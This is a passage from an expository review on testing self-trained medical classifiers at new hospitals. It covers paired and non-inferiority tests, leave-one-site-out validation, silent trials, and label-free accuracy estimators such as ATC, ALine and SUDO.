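Retraining a model can change its accuracy by chance. The ordinary tumour detector's accuracy at hospital 5 has a standard deviation of 7.4 points across training runs, so the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 7.4, or 10.5 points. If the variation is roughly normal, about a third of such pairs would differ by more than ten points even without self-training. Researchers who want to know whether a method causes losses therefore need to repeat the training several times. A hospital needs to know how the particular model it will install performs, and good results from other training runs are weak evidence of that.

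### Does accuracy at home predict accuracy elsewhere?

There is a serious argument that home tests are more informative than these examples suggest. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, evaluated more than 3,000 models and found that those with higher accuracy on familiar data were usually more accurate on unfamiliar data too. The relationship was often close to a straight line once they had rescaled both accuracies:

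Φ⁻¹(outside accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(home accuracy) + b.

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 97.5% becomes 1.96. If a is 0.7 and b is 0, a model with 90% accuracy on data like its training data would have about 82% on unfamiliar data, and one with 95% would have about 88%. The line explained 98% of the variation between models for satellite images from later years, and over 99% for several new versions of standard photograph collections. It held across different types of network, amounts of data and lengths of training.

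Camelyon17 was one of the exceptions. Among models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals, accuracy at the held-out hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging ten training runs of each model didn't remove the variation, and strong image distortion only reduced it.

The trend is also less useful for judging self-training than for choosing between very different models. Miller and colleagues compared models across a wide range of accuracies, but a round of self-training may raise home accuracy by only one percentage point, and a small departure from the trend can easily outweigh that gain. Their mathematical explanation also assumes that the model has learned nothing about how the new population differs. A student trained on pseudo-labels for the new hospital's images has learned something about that difference, so its accuracy there may fall above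 or below the trend.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that accuracy on unseen domains can fall as accuracy on the training domains rises. They took ten Camelyon17 networks and retrained only the last layer of each, for between one and ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions with slightly higher accuracy at the training hospitals tended to have lower accuracy at the held-out one. The pattern disappeared when they plotted all ten networks together and kept only the versions trained for ten passes, which may be why earlier studies missed it. They found inverse relationships to some extent in four of five other datasets. A developer who stops training when accuracy at the training hospitals peaks may therefore miss the version that would have been most accurate elsewhere.

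Wrong labels can cause such a reversal. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region partly predicted the answer. With correct labels, models that were more accurate on familiar images were also more accurate on unfamiliar ones. They then added random errors to the labels, with a probability of one half. Among models that had memorised every label, those with higher accuracy on familiar images had lower accuracy on unfamiliar ones. The relationship stayed positive, though weaker, among models that had not memorised every label.

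The likely reason is that a model has to use irrelevant features to reproduce random mistakes. Their theorem gives a lower limit on the resulting damage for a simple linear model. Suppose the model uses k irrelevant features with equal weights w, and at the new site each one shifts by m on average in the direction that lowers the score, with spread σ. If C is the highest score any positive case gets at home, the chance that a positive case turns negative at the new site is at least

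1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = k · (m − C/(kw))² / (2σ²).

With m = 0.5, σ = 1 and C/w = 5, the limit is 46% for 20 irrelevant features and almost 100% for 100.

Sanyal and colleagues didn't test pseudo-labels. A teacher's mistakes follow patterns in the images, so a student could copy many of them without memorising individual cases. The result is still a reason to avoid training a student until it fits every pseudo-label, and to distrust a home test when many of those labels may be wrong.

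Researchers also dispute whether the straight line reflects the world or the benchmarks. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular benchmarks show the trend because they contain no harmful change in the shortcuts that models rely on. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that the trend can come from averaging over very different outside cases. Their method, OODSelect, searches the outside data for subsets in which the trend doesn't hold. According to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at a second, although their average there was high. A search for reversals will tend to find the most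 dramatic ones, so this figure doesn't estimate what usually happens, but it does show that a good average at an outside hospital can hide a failure.

### A sealed set of outside cases

The basic safeguard is to set aside real, labelled cases from outside hospitals and never use them for training, tuning or choosing between models. Testing on these cases can reveal losses that a home test misses, as at hospital 5, and also gains, as with the synthetic X-rays of Moroianu and colleagues.

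The test set has to stay sealed because the best of several scores is partly luck. If ten retrained models are equally good and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best score will be 2.3 points too high on average. Developers who need outside cases for tuning should take them from a different hospital, as Sagawa and colleagues did with hospital 4. Developers who adjust a model after it fails the sealed test and then test it again on the same cases are tuning on the test set.

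The sealed cases should also stay out of the unlabelled pool, because otherwise the student trains on the teacher's pseudo-labels for the same images it is later tested on. Training on other unlabelled images from the same hospital is legitimate, but the result then doesn't apply to hospitals that contributed no images to training.

Adding more patients doesn't make up for testing at too few hospitals. Suppose the true effect of self-training varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 4 points. With three hospitals, the estimated average effect has a standard error of at least 4/√3, or about 2.3 points, however many patients are tested at each one. Testing on the sealed set also can't detect problems with scanners, diseases or patient groups that none of its hospitals have.

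### Comparing both models on the same cases

When the parent and the retrained model read the same cases, most verdicts will usually agree. Only the disagreements affect the difference in accuracy. Let b be the number of cases that the parent gets right and the retrained model gets wrong, c the number where the reverse is true, and n the total. Then

Δ = (c − b) / n,

and McNemar's test, the standard test for such pairs, uses

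z = (c − b) / √(b + c).

A value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level.

Suppose 70 of 470 verdicts change, 47 from right to wrong and 23 from wrong to right. Accuracy has fallen by 24/470, or 5.1 points. Here z is −2.9, and the 95% confidence interval for Δ runs from −8.6 to −1.6 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall.

To plan the test, let d be the share of verdicts that change and Δ the drop the developer wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting it with a two-sided 5% test, the number of cases needed is approximately

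n = (1.96 · √d + 0.84 · √(d − Δ²))² / Δ².

| Drop in accuracy | 10% of verdicts change | 15% change | 25% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 80 | 120 | 190 |
| 5 points | 310 | 470 | 780 |
| 2 points | 1,960 | 2,940 | 4,900 |

The developer can measure d by running both models, before collecting any labels. Testing the two models on separate groups of patients would take about 900 cases per model to distinguish 85% accuracy from 80%, or 1,800 in total. The paired test needs fewer because a run of difficult patients affects both models equally.

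Experts can label even fewer cases. In a yes-or-no task, cases on which the models agree add nothing to Δ, so experts need to label only the 70 or so disagreements out of 470. But those labels measure only the difference between the models, so they won't reveal patients whom both models miss.

Sensitivity is much harder to test because only patients with the disease count towards it. If 15% of verdicts on these patients change, detecting a five-point drop in sensitivity takes 470 of them. At a prevalence of 2%, a hospital would have to test 23,500 patients to find that many. To detect the same drop in a group that makes up 5% of patients, it would have to test 470,000. Accuracy isn't a good substitute, since at this prevalence a ten-point fall in sensitivity lowers accuracy by only 0.2 points, and a slight improvement among healthy patients would offset that loss.

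A practical way to test sensitivity is to look for known positive cases in the archives of several hospitals. The developer can sample healthy patients separately to test specificity. But the resulting mix of sick and healthy patients is artificial, so the set is unsuitable for checking calibration unless the developer corrects for the mix.

All these figures are for independent cases. If each patient supplies ten tissue patches, and outcomes within a patient have a correlation of 0.5, the required number of patches is multiplied by 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 470 cases become about 2,600 patches from 260 patients. A huge number of patches from ten slides, as in the hospital 5 test, is therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent cases.

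### Why "no significant difference" doesn't show safety

Small tests rarely detect a loss, so a requirement to show no significant difference is easier to pass with less data. Suppose a developer tests 100 cases and 15 verdicts change, ten for the worse and five for the better. Accuracy has fallen by five points, but z is −1.3 and the p-value is 0.20, so the developer could truthfully report no significant difference. Yet the confidence interval runs from a loss of 12.5 points to a gain of 2.5, so the test hasn't ruled out a serious loss.

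A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the retrained model is unacceptably worse, and the data must show otherwise. Before the test, doctors and developers agree on the largest loss they would accept, called the margin. The model passes only if the whole confidence interval for the change in accuracy lies above minus the margin. With a margin of 2 points, an interval from −1.5 to +2.5 passes and an interval from −3 to +1 fails. A small test makes a pass less likely because its interval is wide.

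If the two models are in fact equally accurate, the number of cases needed for an 80% chance of passing is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · d / margin².

When 15% of verdicts change, the test needs about 470 cases for a margin of 5 points, 2,940 for 2 points and 11,800 for 1 point. The margin should depend on how much a missed diagnosis harms the patient, not on how many cases are available. Sensitivity and specificity each need their own margin, since a gain in one can offset a loss in the other.

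A change in accuracy that isn't statistically significant can still be reassuring if its confidence interval is narrow. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues followed models that predict delirium, sepsis and kidney injury at two German hospitals. At one hospital, the kidney model's AUROC was 0.898 in 2020 and 0.907 in 2021 (p = 0.242). The reported test statistic implies a confidence interval of roughly −0.006 to +0.024 for the change, so the model would have passed a test that allowed a drop of up to 0.01.

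In the same study, AUROC didn't change significantly for any of the models, but the calibration of the sepsis and delirium models shifted. A test of AUROC alone would have missed this shift. It may have been harmless, because it had no detectable effect on the estimated benefit of using the models.

### Leaving one hospital out

A developer with labelled data from several hospitals can simulate testing at a new one by training the model on all but one hospital, testing it on the one left out, and repeating until each hospital has been left out once.

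Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, tested how well cross-validation predicts accuracy at a new site. They had 103,438 heart recordings from five sources, some of which combine several hospitals. They set aside each source in turn as the new site and used the other four to predict the model's AUROC there, either by splitting the pooled data at random or by leaving out one source at a time. The table shows how far the predictions exceeded the true AUROC, averaged over the five new sites, with the standard deviation in brackets.

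| Model | Random split | One source left out |
|---|---|---|
| Residual network | 0.112 (0.113) | −0.006 (0.137) |
| Transformer | 0.040 (0.026) | −0.030 (0.034) |
| Logistic regression | 0.047 (0.041) | 0.001 (0.045) |
| Boosted decision trees | 0.068 (0.033) | 0.004 (0.026) |

Random splits overestimated performance for every model. Leaving a source out removed most of this bias, but the individual estimates usually still varied widely. For the residual network, a single estimate could easily be wrong by 0.1 in either direction, and with only five sites, the average error of −0.006 has a standard error of about 0.06. Leaving a source out can also slightly underestimate performance, because each trial model learns from one hospital fewer than the final model.

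Model-made labels can easily enter a test set. The Shandong hospital's records didn't show whether abnormal recordings had a normal heart rhythm, so Leinonen and colleagues trained a small model on the other sources to fill in this label. This affected only one of 17 labels, but for that label the test partly measured agreement with another model.

Leave-one-hospital-out testing of self-training has to exclude the hospital from every step. If the teacher has trained on hospital B's labels, its pseudo-labels can pass information from those labels to the student, and B is no longer unseen. For each hospital left out, the developer therefore needs to retrain the teacher, produce new pseudo-labels, train a new student and compare that student with its own teacher. This tests the training procedure, not the final model, which has trained on all the hospitals. Because identically trained models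 can differ so much, the final model still needs its own test on outside data kept sealed during development.

### Testing many patient groups

A report for each group should give the parent's score, the retrained model's score, the difference and its confidence interval. This can reveal a loss that the average hides, as the benefit ratios of Zhu and colleagues did for online comments. The difficulty is that testing many groups produces false alarms. If self-training has no effect on any of 20 independent groups, the chance that at least one shows a significant change at the 5% level is

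1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

A common remedy is Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) applied it when comparing a score between NIH and Stanford for six findings on chest X-rays. The score came from saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced a classifier. The p-value for collapsed lung was the fourth smallest of the six, so the correction multiplied it by three, from 0.000039 to 0.00012.

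The study's pooled result was also misleading. The score was significantly lower at Stanford for five of the six findings, but there was almost no difference when all findings were pooled (p = 0.58). One likely reason is that the NIH pool contained about 7,400 flags for findings other than these six, while the Stanford pool contained seven such flags.

Correcting for false alarms makes real losses more likely to go unnoticed unless each group has more cases. The simplest correction for 20 groups lowers the significance threshold from 5% to 0.25%, which nearly doubles the number of cases needed in each group. A non-inferiority test needs no correction if the model has to pass in every group, because testing more groups can't make it easier for a harmful model to pass. However, a good model also becomes less likely to pass as more groups are tested. If it has a 90% chance of passing in each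 of ten independent groups, its chance of passing in all of them is only 35%.

Reporting only the worst group is also misleading. Suppose there are 20 groups of 100 patients, 15% of verdicts change, and self-training has no real effect on any group. The measured change in each group has a standard deviation of 3.9 points, so the worst group will seem to lose about seven points on average. In very small groups, chance can also inflate the measured accuracy. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that developers who try many settings may select a model that classified two minority examples correctly by chance. In its experiments, group accuracy on the validation data greatly overestimated group accuracy on the test data.

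D'Amour and colleagues used a permutation test to separate real group differences from noise. They trained ten models to classify skin conditions and found that accuracy varied more between models for some skin types than overall. They then shuffled the skin-type labels many times and recalculated the variation. For one skin type, with 798 photographs, the observed variation was larger than all but 3% of the shuffled results. For another, with 437 photographs, chance could reasonably explain the variation. A third had only 109 photographs, too few for a reliable answer.

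A sensible plan is to choose a few groups in advance for medical reasons, such as children or patients with untreated disease, and to collect enough cases to apply a margin to each. Developers can still search the other groups for losses, as long as they check any loss they find on new patients.

### Testing every generation

Testing only the final model can miss when accuracy began to fall. Small losses can also build up unnoticed if each model is compared only with its parent. If each of five rounds lowers accuracy by 1.5 points, every model is within a 2-point margin of its parent, but the last is 7.5 points worse than the starting model. Evaluators should therefore compare each generation with both its parent and a fixed early version. In the language-model experiments of Wang and colleagues, accuracy peaked between the fourth and ninth rounds, so a single test after three rounds would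 have shown only improvement.

The closest medical precedent is a study of models tested on data from later years. *Model Evaluation in Medical Datasets Over Time* (Zhou, Chen and Lipton, 2022) simulates releasing a model at each point in a dataset's history, training it only on records available by then and testing it on every later period. Most of these models did worse than a random split across all the years had suggested. The random split also tended to favour the wrong type of model. In predicting survival after colon cancer, boosted trees and a neural network did better than logistic regression at first, but worse once the models were more than about four years old.

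Testing models over time can also show what caused a change in performance. In lung cancer records, performance jumped in 1988, when registries introduced a new set of codes for the extent of disease. When the codes disappeared in 2003, performance dropped for models trained only on recent years, but not for those trained on the full history. But Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, found that none of the 23 papers at a 2022 health conference had tested models over time.

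For self-training, the equivalent is a grid of test scores with a row for each generation of the model and a column for each outside hospital and patient group. As developers fill it in repeatedly, they learn which changes raise the scores, and the test set gradually stops measuring accuracy on unseen cases. Adding new cases each round helps, as does having an independent tester who tells the developers only whether the model passed.

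### A silent trial at the new site

In a silent trial, the model runs on current patients at the new hospital, but the doctors don't see its predictions. The hospital later compares these predictions with the final diagnoses, which the model couldn't have influenced. Running the parent model alongside the retrained one gives a paired comparison on the patients for whom the hospital wants to use the retrained model.

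A silent trial, which runs the model in a live system, can catch problems that tests on archived records miss. Archived records may include tests that doctors ordered only after they suspected the disease, which makes prediction look easier than it is. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues removed such features from their training data by hand. In a live system, the model can use only the results available when it makes its prediction.

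Their earlier work gives some indirect evidence of how much live results differ from results on past records. Averaged over three conditions and two hospitals, AUROC was 94.8% on past records and 94.2% in live use. But the models hadn't trained on their own labels, and the study doesn't describe the live test as a silent trial, so it is weak evidence that silent trials would catch a loss from self-training.

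The main obstacle is the time needed to collect enough cases. One of the two hospitals had 189,775 cases over 13 years, or about 14,600 a year, and 1.5% of them involved sepsis. At that rate, collecting 470 sepsis cases would take about two years. Kidney injury affected 16.4%, so 470 cases would take about ten weeks. A trial on a rare disease would need either several hospitals or a wider margin.

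The final diagnoses have limits too. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues took their sepsis and delirium labels from discharge codes, which don't record when a condition began, so they couldn't tell whether an alert came before or after the illness began. A silent trial also covers only the period in which it runs. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues cite a hospital where alerts from a sepsis model more than doubled during the COVID-19 pandemic and staff had to switch it off. And because doctors don't see the predictions during a silent trial, it can't show whether they would notice the retrained model's mistakes or accept them.

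## Can the loss be detected without labels from the new hospital?

The loss can be detected only in part without labels from the new hospital. Unlabelled cases can show that its patients differ from those in the training data, and several methods use such cases to estimate a model's accuracy there. On the Camelyon17 tumour images, these estimates differed from the true accuracy by 5 to 14 points on average. Self-training can also raise the estimates while accuracy falls.

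Developers keep trying to detect the loss without labels because labels are slow and expensive to obtain, while a new hospital's archive may already hold many thousands of unlabelled cases. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, add that outcomes such as death become known too late for a hospital to wait for a measured drop in accuracy before acting.

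### Tests for a change in patients

The simplest check compares the new cases with familiar ones and doesn't try to estimate accuracy. An X-ray has too many pixels for a direct comparison, so black-box shift detection compares the model's outputs instead. The developer runs the model on cases from both hospitals and records the probability of pneumonia it gives each one. Write F(s) for the share of cases with a probability of at most s. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then uses the largest gap between the two hospitals,

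D = max |F_home(s) − F_new(s)|.

With 200 cases from each hospital, a gap of about 0.14 is significant at the 5% level. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) cites work in which about 200 images were enough to detect artificial changes such as cropping and rotation.

A statistically significant gap may be harmless. With 20,000 cases from each hospital, the threshold for significance drops to 0.014, so a trivial difference can exceed it. The outputs will also differ at a hospital with half as much pneumonia, even if the model reads every image as well as before. And the outputs can look the same when accuracy has fallen, for example if the model flags 10% of patients at both hospitals but the wrong ones at the second. Ginsberg and colleagues note that no test on a compressed summary of the data can catch every change, because different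 populations can produce the same summary.

After self-training, an alarm about the new patients also can't be used to tell whether the parent model or the retrained model handles them better, because both models face the same patients.

### Seven hospitals in Toronto

Subasri and colleagues tried this approach on the records of 143,049 patients from five academic and two community hospitals. Their model used laboratory tests, imaging reports and administrative data to predict whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. To compare its outputs between groups, they used the maximum mean discrepancy:

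MMD² = (average similarity within group 1) + (average similarity within group 2) − 2 · (average similarity between the groups).

It is zero if the two groups have the same distribution of outputs. They chose this combination because it worked best on changes they had created artificially.

The test detected a shift when a model trained at community hospitals moved to academic ones, but not in the other direction. It also detected shifts for patients who came from nursing homes or acute-care institutions and for younger age groups, but not between the sexes. At one hospital, it detected changes in how often doctors ordered two blood tests, BNP (for heart failure) and D-dimer (for clots).

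These shifts coincided with worse performance. After the move to academic hospitals, AUROC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or over. For younger patients, AUROC rose by 0.07 but AUPRC fell by 0.26, though a lower death rate could explain part of that fall. AUROC fell more in some groups after the changes in blood tests. It fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease and, after the BNP change, by 0.26 for those with diseases of the nervous system.

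Detection also depended on the time window. The test detected a shift in April 2020, during the first wave, when the researchers used a rolling 14-day window, but it detected none when they pooled all the data from the COVID-19 period. The shift test also raised no alarm when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which doctors use to detect heart damage.

To establish how often an alarm is false, researchers need to measure both the shift and the model's performance over many periods, not just in a few planned comparisons, and check whether the two change together. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* follows this design for models that predict death, using the intensive-care database MIMIC-IV.

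### Making models disagree

Ginsberg and colleagues designed Detectron to test for shifts that matter for a particular model. They train a second model to match the first model's predictions on the training data and contradict them on the new cases. If it can do this without making mistakes on the training data, the training data didn't determine the answers on the new cases. D'Amour and colleagues call this problem underspecification.

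The second model minimises, up to a constant factor,

loss on labelled home cases + λ · disagreement loss on new cases.

In a yes-or-no task, the disagreement loss for a case is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the second model gives to the first model's answer. With more than two classes, it is the average of −log(probability) over the other classes. Ginsberg and colleagues weight this loss by λ = 1/(m + 1), where m is the number of new cases. With ten new cases, contradicting all ten counts for 10/11 as much as getting one home case right, so accuracy at home takes priority.

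The developer then trains further models, each on the new cases where every earlier one's prediction has matched the original model's. The test statistic is the share of new cases where at least one model's prediction differs from the original's. The developer repeats the procedure on home cases that weren't used to develop the original model. A clearly higher share on the new cases is evidence of a harmful shift.

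On images and tabular data, Detectron outperformed earlier tests, particularly with as few as ten new cases. Ginsberg and colleagues prove that a version of the test is valid if the developer holds back some new cases for checking. Holding cases back leaves too few when there are only ten, so the practical version trains on all of them and relies on the comparison with cases from the home hospital. Both versions can raise an alarm, but neither estimates accuracy. The test also covers only covariate shift, in which the relationship between image and diagnosis stays the same.

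### Counting confident predictions

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the model's average confidence. If the model is 80% confident on average at the new hospital, the developer guesses that it is right 80% of the time. This works only if the model is well calibrated there, which a developer can't check without labels.

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), by Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, needs a weaker condition. The developer first measures the model's error on labelled home cases kept out of training, then picks a cut-off t so that

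share of home cases with a score below t = error rate at home.

The estimate for the new hospital is

estimated error = share of new cases with a score below t.

The score can be the model's highest probability or the negative entropy, Σ p log p, which approaches zero as the model becomes certain. Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 home cases, and 900 of them have a confidence of at least 0.75, so the cut-off is 0.75. If 800 of 1,000 new cases reach it, the estimated accuracy is 80%. Some of the home cases above the cut-off can be wrong, as long as the number above it equals the number the model gets right.

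The table gives the average error of each estimate in percentage points. The second method trains two models from different random starts and estimates the error rate as the share of cases on which they disagree.

| Test data | Average confidence | Disagreement of two models | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, natural changes | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
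| Living things, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new subtypes | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC gave the most accurate estimates in every row, but its errors were far larger when the test contained subtypes absent from training. The medical equivalent would be a hospital whose patients have a form of a disease absent from the training data, which is where a developer most needs a reliable estimate.

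### Agreement between models

Disagreement between two models can equal their error rate, but only if they share the right number of mistakes. In a yes-or-no task, let e₁ and e₂ be their error rates and b the share of cases that both get wrong. They disagree on

e₁ + e₂ − 2b

of the cases. If both have error rate e, this equals e only when b = e/2, so that each model shares half of its mistakes with the other. Nothing guarantees this at a new hospital.

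Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to use agreement without that condition. As Miller and colleagues had shown, home and outside accuracy often lie close to a straight line after rescaling with Φ⁻¹. Baek and colleagues discovered that for neural networks, agreement between pairs of models often lies on almost the same line:

Φ⁻¹(agreement on new cases) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(agreement on home cases) + b.

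Here b is the line's intercept. A developer can calculate agreement without labels, and so can train several networks, calculate the agreement of every pair on both sets of cases, and fit a and b. The same line then converts accuracy at the home hospital into an estimate for the new one. For example, if a is 0.9 and b is −0.3, an accuracy of 95% at the home hospital gives an estimate of 88% at the new one.

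This simple version, ALine-S, doesn't directly use how often the model in question agrees with the others on the new cases. ALine-D does. For each pair of models, it estimates their average rescaled accuracy on the new cases as

Φ⁻¹(agreement on new cases) + a · (average rescaled accuracy at home − Φ⁻¹(agreement at home)).

Each pair gives one equation, and with at least three models the developer can solve for the accuracy of each.

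Baek and colleagues tested these methods on Camelyon17, using at least 150 networks. The table gives the average error in percentage points, with satellite images for comparison.

| Method | Satellite images | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|
| ALine-D | 1.3 | 5.5 |
| ALine-S | 1.4 | 8.3 |
| Plain agreement | 9.0 | 6.8 |
| ATC | 1.5 | 11.9 |
| Average confidence | 2.9 | 13.3 |
| Home accuracy minus the fall in confidence | 2.6 | 13.6 |

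Methods that worked well on satellite images did much worse on tumours. Even ALine-D's average error is larger than the five-point drop a developer might want to detect. Part of the error could cancel out when the developer compares two models, but only if the method's estimates for both are off by a similar amount.

Developers can check without labels how well the line fits the agreement between networks. On satellite images, the line explained over 99% of the variation in agreement between pairs of networks. On Camelyon17, it explained only 23% of the variation in agreement and 26% of the variation in accuracy. A developer with no labels from hospital 5 could therefore have seen from the poor fit for agreement that the estimates there were unreliable.

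### SUDO

*A framework for evaluating clinical artificial intelligence systems without ground-truth annotations* (Kiyasseh, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method for clinical data called pseudo-label discrepancy (SUDO). SUDO sorts the new cases into bands by the model's output and tests whether each band contains mostly one class.

Take the skin photographs to which a model gives a 60% to 70% chance of cancer. The developer temporarily labels a sample of them malignant and trains a small classifier to separate them from photographs known to be benign. Next, the developer labels the sample benign and trains another classifier to separate it from known cancers. Both classifiers then face held-out photographs with true labels, and the SUDO value is the difference in their performance:

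SUDO = performance with one temporary label − performance with the other.

If most of the sample really is malignant, the first classifier should do better. If the sample is an even mix, both classifiers do about equally well and the value is close to zero, so the developer should treat predictions in that band as unreliable.

Kiyasseh and colleagues tested SUDO on 656 skin photographs with two models. The first model's AUROC fell from 0.88 on its original data to 0.56 on the photographs, and the second's fell from 0.92 to 0.67. Across ten bands, the size of the correlation between SUDO and the true share of cancers was 0.84 for the first model (a figure caption gives 0.94) and 0.76 for the second. On Camelyon17, it was 0.79 for a model with about 85% accuracy at the held-out hospital.

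With only ten bands, the true correlation behind the 0.76 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.94. A correlation also shows only that the bands are in roughly the right order. None of these results gives an error in percentage points, so they can't be compared directly with the errors of ATC or ALine-D.

Kiyasseh and colleagues tested SUDO on cancer patients' notes, from which a model inferred how well each patient could function in daily life. For notes without a true label, they compared SUDO with the patients' median survival and found a correlation of 0.97 across the bands. Survival isn't the same as daily functioning, but it doesn't depend on what the model predicted.

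They also used SUDO to look for bias. The value was 0.60 for patients with light skin and 0.58 for those with dark skin. This matched the direction of a known gap. Among patients the model called healthy, 83% of those with light skin had no cancer, compared with 78% of those with dark skin. But a difference of 0.02 on so few photographs could easily be chance, so a hospital couldn't rely on it to detect harm to a particular group.

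### Choosing when to stop training

Unlabelled cases may be more useful for choosing between versions of a model than for estimating their accuracy. *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* tried this on Camelyon17. It trained DINOv2, a large pretrained image network, on hospitals 1 to 3 and saved a checkpoint after each pass through the data. The usual way to pick a checkpoint is to test them all on further images from the training hospitals.

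The alternative used a second copy of the network as a labeller. It trained on separate labelled images from the same three hospitals, then gave soft pseudo-labels to about 42,000 images from hospital 5. If ỹ is the labeller's probability of tumour and p is the checkpoint's, each checkpoint's score is its average log-loss,

−(1/n) · Σ [ỹ log p + (1 − ỹ) log(1 − p)],

and the lowest score wins. The table gives the log-loss of the chosen checkpoints on the other half of hospital 5's images, measured with true labels. The number of passes is in brackets.

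| Training run | Chosen on hospitals 1–3 | Chosen with pseudo-labels | Chosen with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.94 (8) | 0.66 (1) | 0.66 (1) |
| 2 | 2.28 (18) | 1.08 (2) | 0.32 (5) |
| 3 | 2.05 (21) | 0.71 (13) | 0.31 (2) |
| Average | 2.09 | 0.82 | 0.43 |

Selecting checkpoints by testing on the training hospitals always led to late ones that did badly at hospital 5. Using pseudo-labels instead led to a better checkpoint in every run, and to the best one available in the first run. In that run, accuracy at hospital 5 was 73.2% for the checkpoint selected with pseudo-labels and 53.1% for the one selected on the training hospitals.

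Choosing a better checkpoint can still leave a poor model. Half of the test images show tumour, so a model that always predicted 50% would have a log-loss of 0.69. Two of the three checkpoints chosen with pseudo-labels did worse than that. In the third run, the chosen checkpoint classified 75.7% of the images correctly but was far too confident when it was wrong. Choosing with true labels would have given a checkpoint with 86.1% accuracy.

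The pseudo-labels also made performance look better than it was, understating the true loss at every checkpoint in the first run. The pseudo-label score was 0.35 after the first pass, when the true loss was 0.66, and 0.48 after the sixth, when the true loss was 1.13.

According to the theory behind the method, a labeller that follows its training data closely is better than one with smoother but more biased predictions, because consistent errors don't average out. In a simulation, a labeller with too much smoothing led to about ten times as much excess loss as the best one (0.114 against 0.011). But the theory assumes pure covariate shift, and the paper acknowledges that a change of hospital probably breaks this assumption. The evidence for the Camelyon17 result is therefore limited to three runs and one target hospital.

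### What self-training does to the estimates

Garg and colleagues trained their models only on data from the familiar source, apart from general pretraining. Their error figures for ATC therefore don't cover a student trained on pseudo-labelled images from the new hospital. The developer would be judging such a student on the kind of images it was trained on.

In this invented scenario, the parent model from the ATC example is right on 90% of home cases, and ATC correctly estimates its accuracy at hospital B as 80%. Its developers use it to label hospital B's archive and train a student model on those labels. The student repeats most of the parent's mistakes with more confidence and adds a few of its own. Its accuracy is 91% at home and 77% at hospital B.

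To apply ATC to the student, the developers choose a new cut-off that 910 of the 1,000 home cases pass. The student is very confident about hospital B's images because it has trained on them, so 940 of 1,000 new cases pass. ATC's accuracy estimate rises from 80% to 94%, while true accuracy falls by three points.

Plain agreement fails in the same way. If two separately trained parents are each wrong on 200 of hospital B's 1,000 cases and share 100 of those mistakes, they disagree on 200 cases, so their agreement matches their accuracy at 80%. If two students trained on the same pseudo-labels are each wrong on 230 cases but share 210 of those mistakes, they disagree on only 40 cases, so their agreement is 96% although their accuracy is 77%.

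| Invented figures for hospital B | True accuracy | ATC | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Student | 77% | 94% | 96% |

ATC's estimate goes wrong when the student's confidence rises more at hospital B than at home. If confidence rose equally at both, the cut-off would rise too and the estimate would stay the same. Agreement-on-the-line can work even when the models resemble each other. When Baek and colleagues applied ALine-D to checkpoints from a single training run, its average error was only 2.2 points on one photograph collection and 3.6 on another. But shared pseudo-labels could increase agreement at hospital B much more than at home, which would raise the whole line and every estimate with it.

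There is some experimental evidence for both effects. Self-training improved the accuracy of the classifier that Rusak and colleagues adapted to damaged photographs but worsened its calibration. In the chains of classifiers that Wyllie and colleagues trained, successive models kept agreeing almost perfectly while accuracy fell. These experiments cover average confidence and plain agreement, so we can't use them to work out how large the error would be for ATC or ALine-D on a self-trained medical model.

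Detectron could also miss the problem if hospital B's pseudo-labelled images count as training data. The second model then has to match the student on those images, which makes it hard to train it to disagree on similar new ones, even where the pseudo-labels are wrong. The test measures whether the training data determine the prediction, which they can do even when their labels are wrong.

SUDO should be less sensitive to inflated confidence, because it trains new classifiers to check each band. Kiyasseh and colleagues overtrained a product-review model until its probabilities became extreme, and SUDO still tracked the model's performance. However, SUDO depends on clean labels in the held-out set. In a simulation, randomly flipping half of these labels cut the correlation from 0.99 to 0.33. Labels copied from a deployed model would have more consistent errors, which might affect SUDO differently.

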